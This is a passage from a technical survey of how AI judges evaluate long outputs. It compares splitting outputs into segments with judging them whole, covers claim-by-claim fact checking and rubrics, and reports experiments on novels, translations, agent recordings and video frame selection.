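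A more direct solution is to have the judge check each whole output for contradictions and use the result as a veto. If this check finds the contradiction 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm, overall accuracy rises to 80%, since guessing is right in half of the remaining cases. The check brings back the long prompt that splitting was supposed to avoid, though its task is narrower than judging overall quality.

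Tests of such systems need a control, because a judge can appear to detect faults that don't show in the text it is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into recordings of a customer-support agent and showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the recordings containing them, so it must have been reacting to something else. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate at which the judge flags the original, sound recordings from the rate at which it flags the altered ones. The same control would work for a split judge. A tester could insert a contradiction between two segments and check whether the judge flags the altered output more often than the original.

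### What splitting costs

Splitting doesn't reduce the total text the judge reads, because it still has to read every segment, and each prompt repeats the instructions and context. For example, two reports might be 10,000 tokens each, with 1,000 tokens of instructions per prompt. Split comparisons might add another 1,000 tokens of context per prompt and one initial call that reads both reports to summarise them and match their segments.

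| Procedure | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | 2 | 22,000 |
| Direct comparison in both orders | 2 | 42,000 |
| Five segments in both orders | 11 | 81,000 |
| Five segments and the whole reports, in both orders | 13 | 123,000 |
| Twenty segments in both orders | 41 | 141,000 |

In this example, judging five segments takes about twice as much input text as direct comparison, and adding a comparison of the whole reports makes it about three times as much. The table leaves out the text the judge writes, which also grows with the number of verdicts. Separate calls can run at the same time, so splitting needn't take longer unless the judge keeps a running memory, in which case each segment has to wait for the one before it.

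Yang and Jin measured the cost of judging their 150 test novels five times with GPT-4o. They repeated the evaluation because the scores varied from run to run. Scoring every chapter and averaging cost $416, and updating a running review cost $499. Judging from a summary of the whole book cost only $94, since GPT-4o had to read each novel just once to summarise it and could reuse the summary in all five evaluations. The saving comes at the price of detail, because a judge can't detect a fault that the summary leaves out. (The published token counts, between 4 and 13 million, are too low for these runs. Reading 150 novels of average length once would take about 18 million.)

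CompareDR uses more tokens. Its main evaluation used at least 688 million for 1,440 pairs of reports, or about 478,000 per pair, including those used to score individual reports and check against outside sources. Much of this total comes from comparing every system with every other. When Wu and colleagues compared a new system with two existing ones instead of six, they used an estimated 64% fewer tokens, and the new system's total score changed by an average of 0.3 points out of 100.

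## Tests of splitting against judging the whole

The arithmetic of combining verdicts shows when splitting could help, but the actual benefit has to be tested by experiment. A direct test would have the same judge compare pairs of long outputs with known expert preferences, first whole and then segment by segment, and count how often each method picked the output the experts preferred. A limited literature search found no such experiment for language models or vision-language models, and nothing close for proofs or recordings of failed agents. In some of the nearest tests, the judge scores outputs separately instead of comparing them. In others, the outputs are short, or the segments all go into one prompt and get one verdict.

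### Novels judged whole and by chapter

Yang and Jin came closest to comparing the two approaches on very long texts. They had six AI judges score novels, and compared the scores with readers' average ratings on Goodreads, a review website. Each judge scored the books in three ways, by averaging chapter scores, by updating a running review, and by reading only a summary. For two of the judges, Yang and Jin also tried putting the whole book in one prompt. The table shows Kendall's tau between each judge's overall scores and the readers' ratings.

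| Judge | Whole book | Chapter average | Running review | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.055 | 0.152 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 0.048 | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.144 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | – | 0.138 | 0.099 | 0.130 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.116 | 0.067 | 0.124 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | – | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.083 |

Averaging chapter scores roughly tripled the correlation for both judges that also read whole books, but the correlation was very low to begin with. If we ignore ties, GPT-4o ordered about 53% of book pairs correctly when it read the books whole and about 58% when it scored their chapters.

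The difference is also uncertain. With 150 test books, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.11, slightly more than the gap between the two methods. Both judges show the same gap, but they read the same books, so the second adds little independent evidence. The methods weren't tested on identical sets of books either, because the whole-book test covered only novels that fit into a 128,000-token prompt. Leaving out the longest books should, if anything, have made the whole-book task easier.

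Scoring by chapter raised GPT-4o's correlation for plot from 0.033 to 0.143 and for characters from 0.041 to 0.167, but for writing style only from 0.079 to 0.102. We might have expected style to improve more than plot, since a single chapter shows an author's style well but the plot badly. One reason may be that the judge also received a summary of the story so far with each chapter.

Judging the whole story once from a summary also did nearly as well as averaging the chapters, so much of the benefit may come from giving the judge less text at a time rather than from combining many verdicts. Judges that read whole books tended to write critiques that would fit many novels, even when Yang and Jin asked them to summarise the book first.

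Training made more difference than the choice of method. Yang and Jin trained an eight-billion-parameter model on readers' reviews of 450 other books, and it reached a correlation of 0.277 from summaries alone. The untrained judges therefore made poor use of the information in the summaries about what readers would like.

### Translations at three lengths

Machine translation allows a cleaner comparison because the same text can go to the judge in small or large pieces. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, used translations from WMT24, an annual competition in which human annotators mark the errors in each system's output. They had three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mark the errors and rate the severity of each. They added up the penalties to score each translation system, then counted how many pairs of systems each judge ranked in the same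 order as the annotators did.

The judges received the translations in segments of one or a few sentences, as whole documents, and in random groups of five documents. These averaged 103, 507 and 2,713 tokens, including the source text. The translations, judges and human labels were the same at every length.

All three judges reported fewer errors in total when they received more text at once. GPT-4o and Haiku also ranked the systems less accurately. Sonnet did not, perhaps because it missed errors at about the same rate for every system, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

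Domhan and Zhu suspect that the problem lies partly in how much the judges write. Sonnet's list of errors for a whole document averaged about 300 tokens, while its lists for the separate segments came to about 1,000 tokens in total. Ordinary chat replies are rarely longer than about 500 tokens, so a model may tend not to write a very long list, however many errors it could find.

Showing the judge five worked examples of about the right length hardly helped, and neither did asking for an overall quality score along with the errors. Training GPT-4o on about 43,000 annotated examples of mixed lengths worked much better and kept its rankings of systems accurate at every length. The trained model marked fewer errors than the other versions at the two shorter lengths, so a judge doesn't have to find the most errors to rank systems well.

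*Focus sentence prompting*, which needs no training, gives the judge the full source and translation in every prompt but asks it to assess only one sentence of the translation. This largely stopped the judge from marking fewer errors and ranking less accurately as inputs grew longer. The errors it marked in long inputs also matched the annotators' more closely. The judge had as much text to read as before, so its main difficulty must have been assessing so much at once. A developer may therefore be able to split the judge's task while still showing it the whole output.

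This method repeats the whole document for every sentence, although providers can store the repeated text to reduce the cost. It also can't penalise a translation for leaving out an entire sentence, because there is no sentence to assess.

The test favours splitting in two ways. Each document's labels are the labels for its segments joined together, so a judge gains little by noticing how distant parts fit together. The groups of five also contain unrelated documents, whereas the sections of a research report depend on one another. Domhan and Zhu didn't separately analyse errors that appear only across a document, such as inconsistent terms. Since about half of each input is the source text, the translations in the longest condition are probably not much longer than a thousand tokens.

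A task that doesn't involve judging outputs provides weaker evidence in the same direction. In *Text Chunking for Document Classification for Urban System Management* (2025), models and three people classified the same ten documents on 17 dimensions. When the models read the documents in chunks, they agreed more with the people, but the overall difference was significant only at the 10% level.

### Verdicts on fragments

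*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split outputs much more finely and checked the result against human preferences. Its judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first reads the whole output and writes down observations. It then picks out the fragments relevant to a criterion, describes what each one does, and marks it as positive or negative. In an explanation of T cells for a young child, for example, a phrase about cells "shooting their special microscopic guns" might be marked positive for engagement but negative for suitability for the child's age. The output's score is the share of its fragments marked positive, so every fragment counts equally.

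All of this happens in one prompt. The judge needed to read the whole output first, because it often missed things otherwise.

Kim and colleagues compared this method with asking the same model for a single score from 1 to 5. They used pairs of answers from RewardBench, leaving out the mathematics and coding questions. Both methods scored each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score was chosen as the better one.

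| Type of pair | Share of positive fragments | Single score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 84.2% | 74.1% |
| Difficult chat | 55.9% | 52.9% |
| Safety | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| All | 80.1% | 75.5% |

Scoring fragments gave a better result in every group, but splitting may have little to do with this. The share of positive fragments can take many more values than a five-point score, so it probably produces fewer ties. Kim and colleagues noticed that two poor answers sometimes got the same single score when the fragments showed which had more problems. Wang, Zhang and Choi got a gain of similar size on RewardBench by using averaged scores, without splitting the outputs. A fair test of splitting would need an equally fine-grained score for the whole output.

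The method also gave every fragment the same weight, even if one mattered far more than the rest, and neglected qualities of the whole answer, such as structure and level of detail. When a user asked how to stab a balloon to make it pop, the judge marked several sentences of an answer as harmful, though they were harmless in context. These answers were short, and such faults could become more serious in a long report.

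### What users gained from fragments

Kim and colleagues also built an interface, called Evalet, that displays the fragments and their verdicts. Ten people who had worked with language models used it to inspect 100 short horror stories or 100 advertisements, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each person used Evalet for one type of text and, for the other, a display that gave only an overall score and explanation for each text.

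Both displays drew on the same evaluations by the same judge. The overall explanation summarized the judge's comments on the fragments. The study therefore compares two ways of presenting verdicts to people, and can't show which way of reaching a verdict is more accurate.

People found more of the judge's mistakes with the fragment display, an average of 3.4 against 2.3. Several said they could check a short passage and a short comment quickly, whereas with the overall explanations they had to reread the whole text. Some participants ignored those explanations. With the fragment display, people were also more confident that they could fix the problems they found in the texts, rating their confidence 5.1 out of 7 against 3.0. But they found fewer such problems, 2.7 against 3.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some felt they lost sight of a text's overall structure and coherence.

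In a second task, each person was asked to correct two given faults in the judge, either by rewriting its criterion or by adding examples for it to follow. Kim and colleagues then tested the revised judge on new texts and measured how often the faults were gone. The table shows the averages.

| Texts | Fragment display | Whole-output display |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 77.0% | 72.7% |
| Horror stories | 24.9% | 37.7% |

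The whole-output display did better on the horror stories, but each figure came from only five people, and Kim and colleagues didn't test the differences for significance. They attribute the result to the interface. The fragment display made people use an entire fragment as an example, and some fragments ran to several sentences, while the whole-output display let people select just the phrase they meant. The irrelevant sentences probably made the correction less precise for the judge. So the 37.7% is better evidence for letting people choose their own examples than for judging outputs whole.

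### PORTIA and its matched parts

Older and better known than Evalet is PORTIA, the method by Li and colleagues from 2023. They designed it to reduce order bias in direct comparison, and it works as follows:

1. PORTIA finds all the sentence boundaries in both answers. If an answer contains code, a parser finds places to cut that won't break up a statement.
2. It cuts each answer into k parts of about equal length, moving each cut to the nearest boundary. Li and colleagues normally used three parts.
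3. It puts the matching parts next to each other in one prompt: the first part of answer A, the first part of answer B, the second part of A, and so on. The judge gives one verdict, and then another with A and B swapped. If the two verdicts agree, PORTIA returns that verdict.
4. If they disagree, PORTIA searches for the cuts that make the matching parts most alike, and the judge tries again in both orders. If the verdicts still disagree, there is no result.

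The search in the last step is meant to align the answers by meaning, but it only counts shared words. For two parts with word sets W₁ and W₂, the similarity is

s = |W₁ ∩ W₂| / max(|W₁|, |W₂|)

PORTIA adds up s over the k pairs of parts and keeps the cuts with the highest total. If each answer has 20 places to cut, there are 190 ways to cut it into three parts, which gives 36,100 combinations for the two answers. With four parts, there are about 1.3 million combinations.

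PORTIA splits two answers into segments and interleaves them, but the judge still reads both answers in full, in a slightly longer prompt than before, and makes one overall choice. It gives no separate verdicts on the segments, so a vote can't cancel out errors in them. PORTIA's results therefore show how a judge handles interleaved answers, but provide little evidence about judging segments separately.

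Li and colleagues tested PORTIA on the 80 MT-Bench questions, using answers from eight pairs of models. The judge either chose the better answer, scored each answer, or gave its preference as one number on a scale from the first answer to the second. The table shows how often three of the judges gave the same verdict in both orders, before and after using PORTIA.

| Judge | Choice | Two scores | Preference scale |
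|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4% → 97.0% | 92.8% → 98.0% | 61.5% → 63.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.1% → 88.6% | 39.2% → 54.8% | 78.9% → 98.6% |
| Claude 2 | 28.3% → 83.3% | 47.3% → 65.2% | 50.6% → 94.8% |

Consistency rose in every case, often by a large amount. But PORTIA gives the judge up to two chances to agree with itself, and a second chance raises consistency even if the cuts are useless. A judge that picked A or B at random would agree with itself on half of the pairs after one attempt and 75% after two.

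PORTIA can also make consistent verdicts inconsistent. On the preference scale, it fixed 36% of GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts, or about 14% of all pairs, but overall consistency rose by only two points. If these figures are right, around 12% of pairs must have become inconsistent.

To test whether the verdicts were also better, Li and colleagues had five experts compare answers by GPT-3.5 and Claude to the 80 questions, and took the majority view. With PORTIA, GPT-3.5's agreement with the experts as a judge rose from 55.0% to 63.8% (seven more questions), and GPT-4's rose from 60.0% to 65.0% (four more). Two weaker judges, Qwen and ChatGLM2, improved by one question in total.

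With PORTIA, Claude 2's agreement rose from 6.3% to 47.5%. A judge that guessed would do far better than 6.3%, so verdicts that changed with the order of the answers presumably counted as disagreements. If so, much of the improvement comes from PORTIA obtaining a consistent verdict, and the increase doesn't show that the verdicts Claude 2 already gave became more accurate.

The answers were also very short, with average lengths ranging from 509 characters for Alpaca-13B, a small early chat model, to 2,044 for GPT-4, or very roughly 130 to 500 tokens. GPT-3.5's verdicts were inconsistent on 27% of pairs with a combined length of around 2,000 characters and on 55% of those around 6,000, so longer outputs leave more room for improvement. But a third of a 20,000-token report is still nearly 7,000 tokens, and the matching thirds of two reports may cover different topics. Li and colleagues also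 warn that putting everything in one prompt could exceed the judge's context limit.

### Agent actions judged with and without the later steps

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* measures how much a judge's scores change once it can see later steps. The test used 2,849 actions from 167 recordings of agents in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. The main judge, JEV, is a commercial model that answers a question with a choice or a score instead of text. JEV scored whether each action had helped achieve the goal, at first seeing only the steps up to that action. The researchers then revealed the action's immediate result, followed by the remaining steps in four stages.

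They ranked the actions in each recording by score and measured how far each action moved from its original rank. Adding the immediate result moved actions by an average of 1.95 places, and adding all the later steps moved them by 3.30. The later steps changed the ranking a great deal, given that a random order would move actions by an average of about 5.7 places in a recording of average length, which has about 17 actions.

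In one recording, for example, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. When JEV was given only the steps up to each action, it scored putting the cold mug away, which was a mistake, at 0.79 and opening the microwave, which was necessary, at 0.20. When it was given the whole recording, the scores were 0.60 and 0.76.

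A change in rank doesn't by itself prove that the later scores are more accurate. The researchers also used JEV's scores to train a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, which gives a more direct test. In ALFWorld, the model completed 82.9% of tasks after training on scores from whole recordings and 78.3% after training on scores from the earlier steps alone. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the figures were 71.4% and 66.6%.

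Seeing the whole recording helped only when JEV assessed the action itself. When JEV judged whether the task would succeed after that action, seeing the whole recording lowered the trained model's success rate in ALFWorld from 79.0% to 69.3%. Every action in a recording has the same outcome, so a judge that can see the outcome will give them all similar scores. On average, JEV scored actions that completed part of the task only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when it judged whether the task would succeed, compared with 0.36 higher when it judged whether each action helped.

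As in the translation experiment, judging worked best when the model could see the whole text but had to assess only one small part of it. The recordings had at most 30 actions, though, and coding agents often take many more.

### What a direct test would need

Neither experiment shows that this arrangement would help a judge choose between two long reports. The human scores in Chen and colleagues' RealDeepResearch could provide the labels for a test, since they cover 4,800 pairs of reports on the same question. A judge could compare each pair as whole reports, segment by segment on their own, and segment by segment with both full reports in the prompt.

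Such a test would also have to control for the number of calls to the judge. Judging five segments produces five verdicts, and combining several verdicts reduces random variation even when the judge reads the whole outputs every time. If the judge compared the whole outputs only once, splitting would get credit for that reduction. Both methods should therefore use the same number of calls, for example by repeating the whole comparison five times and taking the majority, and the same rule for ties.

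## Checking claims and criteria one by one

A developer can also divide a judge's work by what it has to check instead of by passage. One method is to list the factual claims in an output and look for evidence for each. The other is to write down what a good output should contain and check the output against each point. Both methods usually score each output separately.

### From a text to a share of supported claims

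Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three language models write short biographies and measured how much of each one Wikipedia supported. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit for this. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported ones. Claim checking therefore works with smaller units:

1. A language model breaks the text into short claims with one piece of information each. "She founded Norvik in 1998 and sold it three years later" becomes "She founded Norvik in 1998" and "She sold it three years later".
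2. The model makes each claim self-contained, so that the second one becomes "Ana Lind sold Norvik in 2001". FActScore has no separate step for this, but SAFE, a successor from 2024, does.
3. A program retrieves passages from a trusted source, and a model decides whether they support the claim.
4. The score is the share of claims with support:

score = supported claims ÷ all claims

This formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether a source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions, but a report on a disputed policy may not.

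When people checked the claims, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. Min and colleagues were surprised that PerplexityAI did not score higher. But irrelevant claims count as failures, and PerplexityAI made more of those than unsupported ones. Without the irrelevant claims, its score would be about 85%.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. They report an error below 2%, meaning its average score for a model was within two points of the human average. That figure depends on using the best version of the checker for each model. The version that worked best for InstructGPT and ChatGPT scored PerplexityAI 9.9 points too low, and a version that was accurate for PerplexityAI scored the other two five to seven points too high. Errors on individual claims can also cancel out. A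 checker that gave every model 50% would be only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT.

A judge's accuracy in checking claims depends heavily on the evidence it is given. When ChatGPT checked InstructGPT's claims from memory, it estimated a factual accuracy score of 82.1%, nearly double the true score. When it was given retrieved passages, it estimated 47.6%.

Checking every claim in a long output takes a lot of work. ChatGPT's biographies had about 35 claims in 155 words, so a 5,000-word report with the same density would have about 1,100, each needing its own search and verdict. A developer could check a sample instead, but should draw it from the whole report, because claims near the end of the biographies were correct less often.

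### Why a short text can outscore a fuller one

The formula measures precision, the share of an output's claims that are right, and does not account for omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

In an invented example, an expert lists 40 facts that a market report should contain. Report X is short and cautious, while report Y covers much more but makes some mistakes.

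| | Report X | Report Y |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 60 |
| Supported claims | 10 | 54 |
| Precision | 100% | 90% |
| Expected facts covered | 10 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Recall | 25% | 80% |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

X wins on precision, although Y contains over five times as many correct claims. The usual correction is to combine precision P with recall R, the share of the expected facts that the output covers:

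F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This puts Y well ahead, but somebody has to write the list of expected facts. It takes less work to set a target number of supported claims, K, and define recall as the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. With a target of 40, Y gets full recall and X still gets 25%. But a report could reach that target with trivial facts, such as the addresses of the companies it covers.

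F1 still gives all mistakes equal weight, even if one of Y's six unsupported claims would bankrupt the client. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, addresses this by weighting claims by risk.

### How extraction errors reach the verdict

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined cases in which a checker was right about a whole text but wrong after splitting it into claims. They found four kinds of extraction error:

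- Omission, including the loss of logical links. "Sales fell because the tax rose" may become "Sales fell" and "The tax rose", which can both be true even if the tax had nothing to do with it.
- Ambiguity, such as a claim about "the research" that doesn't identify which research.
- Over-splitting, which produces redundant claims.
- Alteration, when the extracted claim means something different from the original.

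The extraction method affects which errors occur. FActScore's method tended to split text too finely. VeriScore, which extracts only claims that a checker could verify, tended to leave out context.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether splitting a text helped a checker decide if the whole text was supported. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Random guessing would score 50%. From weakest to strongest, the three checkers are AlignScore, the one from *MiniCheck* (2024), and GPT-4o-mini.

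| Texts | Checker | Not split | VeriScore | Wice | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, 34 tokens | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, 34 tokens | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, 67 tokens | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, 67 tokens | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting makes each claim simpler to check, but every extraction and every search can go wrong. Hu and colleagues express this as a trade-off:

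accuracy without splitting = A(whole text) × (1 − search error)

accuracy with splitting = A(simple claim) × (1 − extraction error) × (1 − combined search error)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on text of that complexity. Suppose a weak checker judges 70% of whole texts and 90% of simple claims correctly, while a strong one judges 88% and 92% correctly. Suppose also that the search error is 5% without splitting, and that the extraction error and the combined search error are 10% each with splitting. Splitting then raises the weak checker's accuracy from 67% to 73% and lowers the strong one's from 84% to 75%. *MiniCheck* reported a similar pattern for GPT-4, whose performance barely changed when it checked claims in parts, although the cost rose two to four times.

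Longer texts benefit more from splitting, at least up to a point. Hu and colleagues made texts of one to nine single-sentence claims from Bing Chat's answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six parts, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Even the longest of these texts is much shorter than a research report.

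The combining rule may cause some of the decline. Hu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the scores (the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals) and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. Suppose a text contains one false claim, which scores 0.1, and every true claim scores 0.9. With five true claims, the mean is 0.39 and the checker correctly rejects the text, but with ten the mean rises to 0.52 and the text passes. In a report with a thousand claims, one false claim would hardly affect the result.

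A majority vote over a claim's parts has the same weakness. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a claim about the degeneration of certain neurons, in which evidence for the other parts can hide the one part that is wrong. Splitting the claim exposes the error, but if two of three parts are true, a majority vote still accepts the whole claim. A rule that rejects a claim when any part is false would correctly reject this one. *CREDENCE* describes its method both ways, so it isn't clear which rule produced its results.

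Each claim also needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims into parts raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with evidence specific to it. When the evidence for the whole claim was repeated for each part instead, F1 barely changed on that dataset and fell by 0.07 on another.

A checker can also end up testing something other than the original claim. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), models broke numerical claims into yes-or-no questions, which lowered accuracy because some questions concerned side issues. Roy Dipta and Ferraro warn in *If We May De-Presuppose* (2025) that a model may take part of a claim for granted. In their example, "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928", a model that only checks whether a Bollywood film has won an Oscar ignores the date.

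There is often more than one reasonable way to split a sentence into claims. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT's splitting with that of human annotators and found different numbers of claims in 66 of 277 sentences. The number of claims can change the score even if every verdict is right. If nine true sentences and one false one each yield one claim, the score is 90%. If the extractor splits the false sentence into four false claims, the score falls to 69%. Splitting too little also causes errors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring error was to leave a complicated statement whole and accept it on evidence for only part of it.

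A careful extractor can avoid most of this damage. *VetScore* found faults, mostly minor, in the extraction for 11 of the 120 passages it inspected. Correcting them changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120. Corrections can also help when the extractor is poor. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o find and fix errors in the claims from FActScore's method, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly higher than without splitting.

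### Checklists and weighted rubrics

A checklist is the simplest kind of rubric. The judge answers yes or no to each item, and the score is the share of items the output satisfies. A weighted rubric takes a weighted mean of the answers, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Some rubrics also subtract points for faults, such as dangerous advice.

Branch-Solve-Merge, a 2023 method, had the judge write its own criteria for each request, assess the answers on each criterion separately, and combine the results. In more recent benchmarks, experts often write the criteria. Physicians wrote them for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical conversations, and ResearchRubrics (2025) applies expert-written rubrics to research reports.

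Rogo, which makes AI tools for finance, uses rubrics for Big Finance Bench that average 17 items per question. Each item concerns retrieval, a definition or a calculation, and has a weight from 1 to 10. A model that finds the right company filing but miscalculates gets credit for the filing. The benchmark's 15,656 items are worth 36,241 points in total, an average of only 2.3 each, so a few heavy items can decide a comparison.

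### Agreement with experts who use the same rubric

A judge may grade differently from experts even with a detailed rubric. In *RealMath-Eval*, four judges graded 224 exam answers by high-school students, using a reference solution and a rubric for every step. They also graded 224 answers written by language models in the style of students. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the expert's score and how often it was off by at least two points.

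| Judge | Exact score, students | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human grader scored 50 of the students' answers with the same rubric, matching the first grader 82% of the time and never differing by two points, so the rubric was clear enough for people. All four judges did better on the answers written by language models, so a test that uses only machine-written outputs may overstate how well a judge applies a rubric to human work.

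The researchers examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In 26 of them, it misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving partial credit for steps after a miscalculation when the expert gave none. In 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting. Rogo deliberately gives partial credit and the exam graders often did not, so a rubric needs to specify how to score the steps after a mistake.

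These answers are much shorter than research reports, and their rubrics are unusually precise. Rubric items for a report, such as "discusses the main risks", leave more room for disagreement.

### Who writes the rubric, and what it leaves out

A model can write a rubric in seconds, but it may leave out points it would also overlook as a judge. An expert who reviews the draft may not notice what's missing, because people tend to accept a plausible list. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends that people write the expected facts themselves, using software that helps them and shows which outputs already contain each fact.

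Qualities that no rubric item mentions don't affect the score. Suppose a rubric for a market report has 20 items on prices, competitors and regulation. A report that satisfies all 20 gets full marks even if it contains an invented statistic about staffing, and a report gets no credit for including an important risk that the expert hadn't thought of. This may be why adding a rubric made every judge in LongJudgeBench less accurate on the content of surveys. Adding an item for overall quality would help, but scoring it would require the kind of broad judgment that the rubric was supposed to replace.

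Items that are easy to check can also be poor substitutes for the qualities they stand for. A rubric might award points for citing sources, for example, but in Min and colleagues' study, PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so sentences with citations were no more likely to be supported than those without.

### Judges that can't answer the question themselves

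A criterion such as "gives the correct tax rate" is useful only if the judge knows the rate. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect.

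Five of those models also served as judges, so Krumdick and colleagues knew which questions each judge could answer itself. In the comparison test, the judge saw one correct and one wrong answer, with either no reference, its own answer as a reference, or an expert's answer as a reference. The table shows the agreement between three of the judges and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Expert's answer |
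|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | no | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

Without a reference answer, agreement fell sharply on questions the judge couldn't answer. Those questions are probably harder in general, but difficulty can't fully explain the drop, because giving the judge an expert's answer restored most of the agreement. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small judge, could do better with an expert's answer than GPT-4o did without one.

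Judges do worse with a wrong reference than with none. Krumdick and colleagues altered some of the experts' answers to make them incorrect and tested all five judges on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Average kappa was 0.69 when the judges were given the expert's answer as a reference, 0.46 when they had no reference and 0.21 when they were given the altered answer. It was 0.61 when the reference was an answer that GPT-4o had written and experts had confirmed. Having an expert check a model's answer therefore gives most of the benefit of an expert-written reference, probably for less work. Skipping that check is risky, since 15 of the 40 GPT-4 reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

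Correcting a judge's scores with statistics can't replace the experts either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. This matters most for new models, which may be more accurate than any available judge.

A long report rarely has a single correct answer, but a rubric can divide the assessment into many small items that do. If an item reads "states that the tax rate is 21%", the judge only has to find that figure in the report. The wording "states the correct tax rate" would make the result depend on the judge's own knowledge. The more specific wording relies on the rubric having the right rate, and it would penalise a report that used a newer one.

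### Which faults each method finds

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that write research reports, lists four qualities to evaluate in such reports: factual accuracy, verified citations, coherent structure and coverage of the key points. Claim checking mainly addresses the first two. A rubric can include all four, but only as far as its items describe them.

| Fault in a long report | Claim checking | Rubric |
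|---|---|---|
| A false figure | finds it if the sources cover the point | finds it if an item gives the right figure |
| A missing subtopic | misses it, unless there is a list of expected facts | finds it if an item names the subtopic |
| A false causal link between two true facts | misses it if extraction drops the link | finds it if an item asks about the reasoning |
| Two passages that contradict each other | finds it if the sources refute one of them | misses it, unless an item asks for consistency |
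| A confusing order of sections | misses it | finds it if an item covers structure and the judge reads the whole report |

Claim checking is better than judging separate passages at catching contradictions within a report. In the earlier example of a report that puts a market at both $4 billion and $6 billion, a consistent source can't support both figures. With several sources, however, the checker might find a page that supports each figure and accept both. To catch the contradiction, it would then have to compare the claims with each other as well as with the evidence.

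## Vision-language judges on long videos and agent recordings

A judge that checks claims against a long video can't take in all of it. At 30 frames a second, 100 hours contain nearly 11 million frames, while a vision-language judge usually gets between one and a few hundred. Choosing those frames is already a form of splitting, because it cuts the recording into pieces and discards nearly all of them before the judge gives a verdict.

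### How video reaches a judge

The simplest method is to space the frames evenly. With 128 frames, a five-minute clip gets one about every two seconds, but a 100-hour collection gets one every 47 minutes. Frames that far apart give a rough idea of the subject but miss nearly every brief event.

Developers usually add the sound, either as audio (if the model accepts it) or as a speech-recognition transcript. A transcript is compact and easy to search, but it leaves out anything people do without mentioning it.

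For long collections, a retrieval program can pick out likely moments:

1. It cuts the videos into short chunks, for example of 30 seconds each.
2. An embedding model turns the frames and transcript of each chunk into a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar content get similar numbers.
3. The program converts the question in the same way and ranks the chunks by their similarity to it.
4. The judge gets a few frames from each of the top-ranked chunks, along with their transcript or audio.

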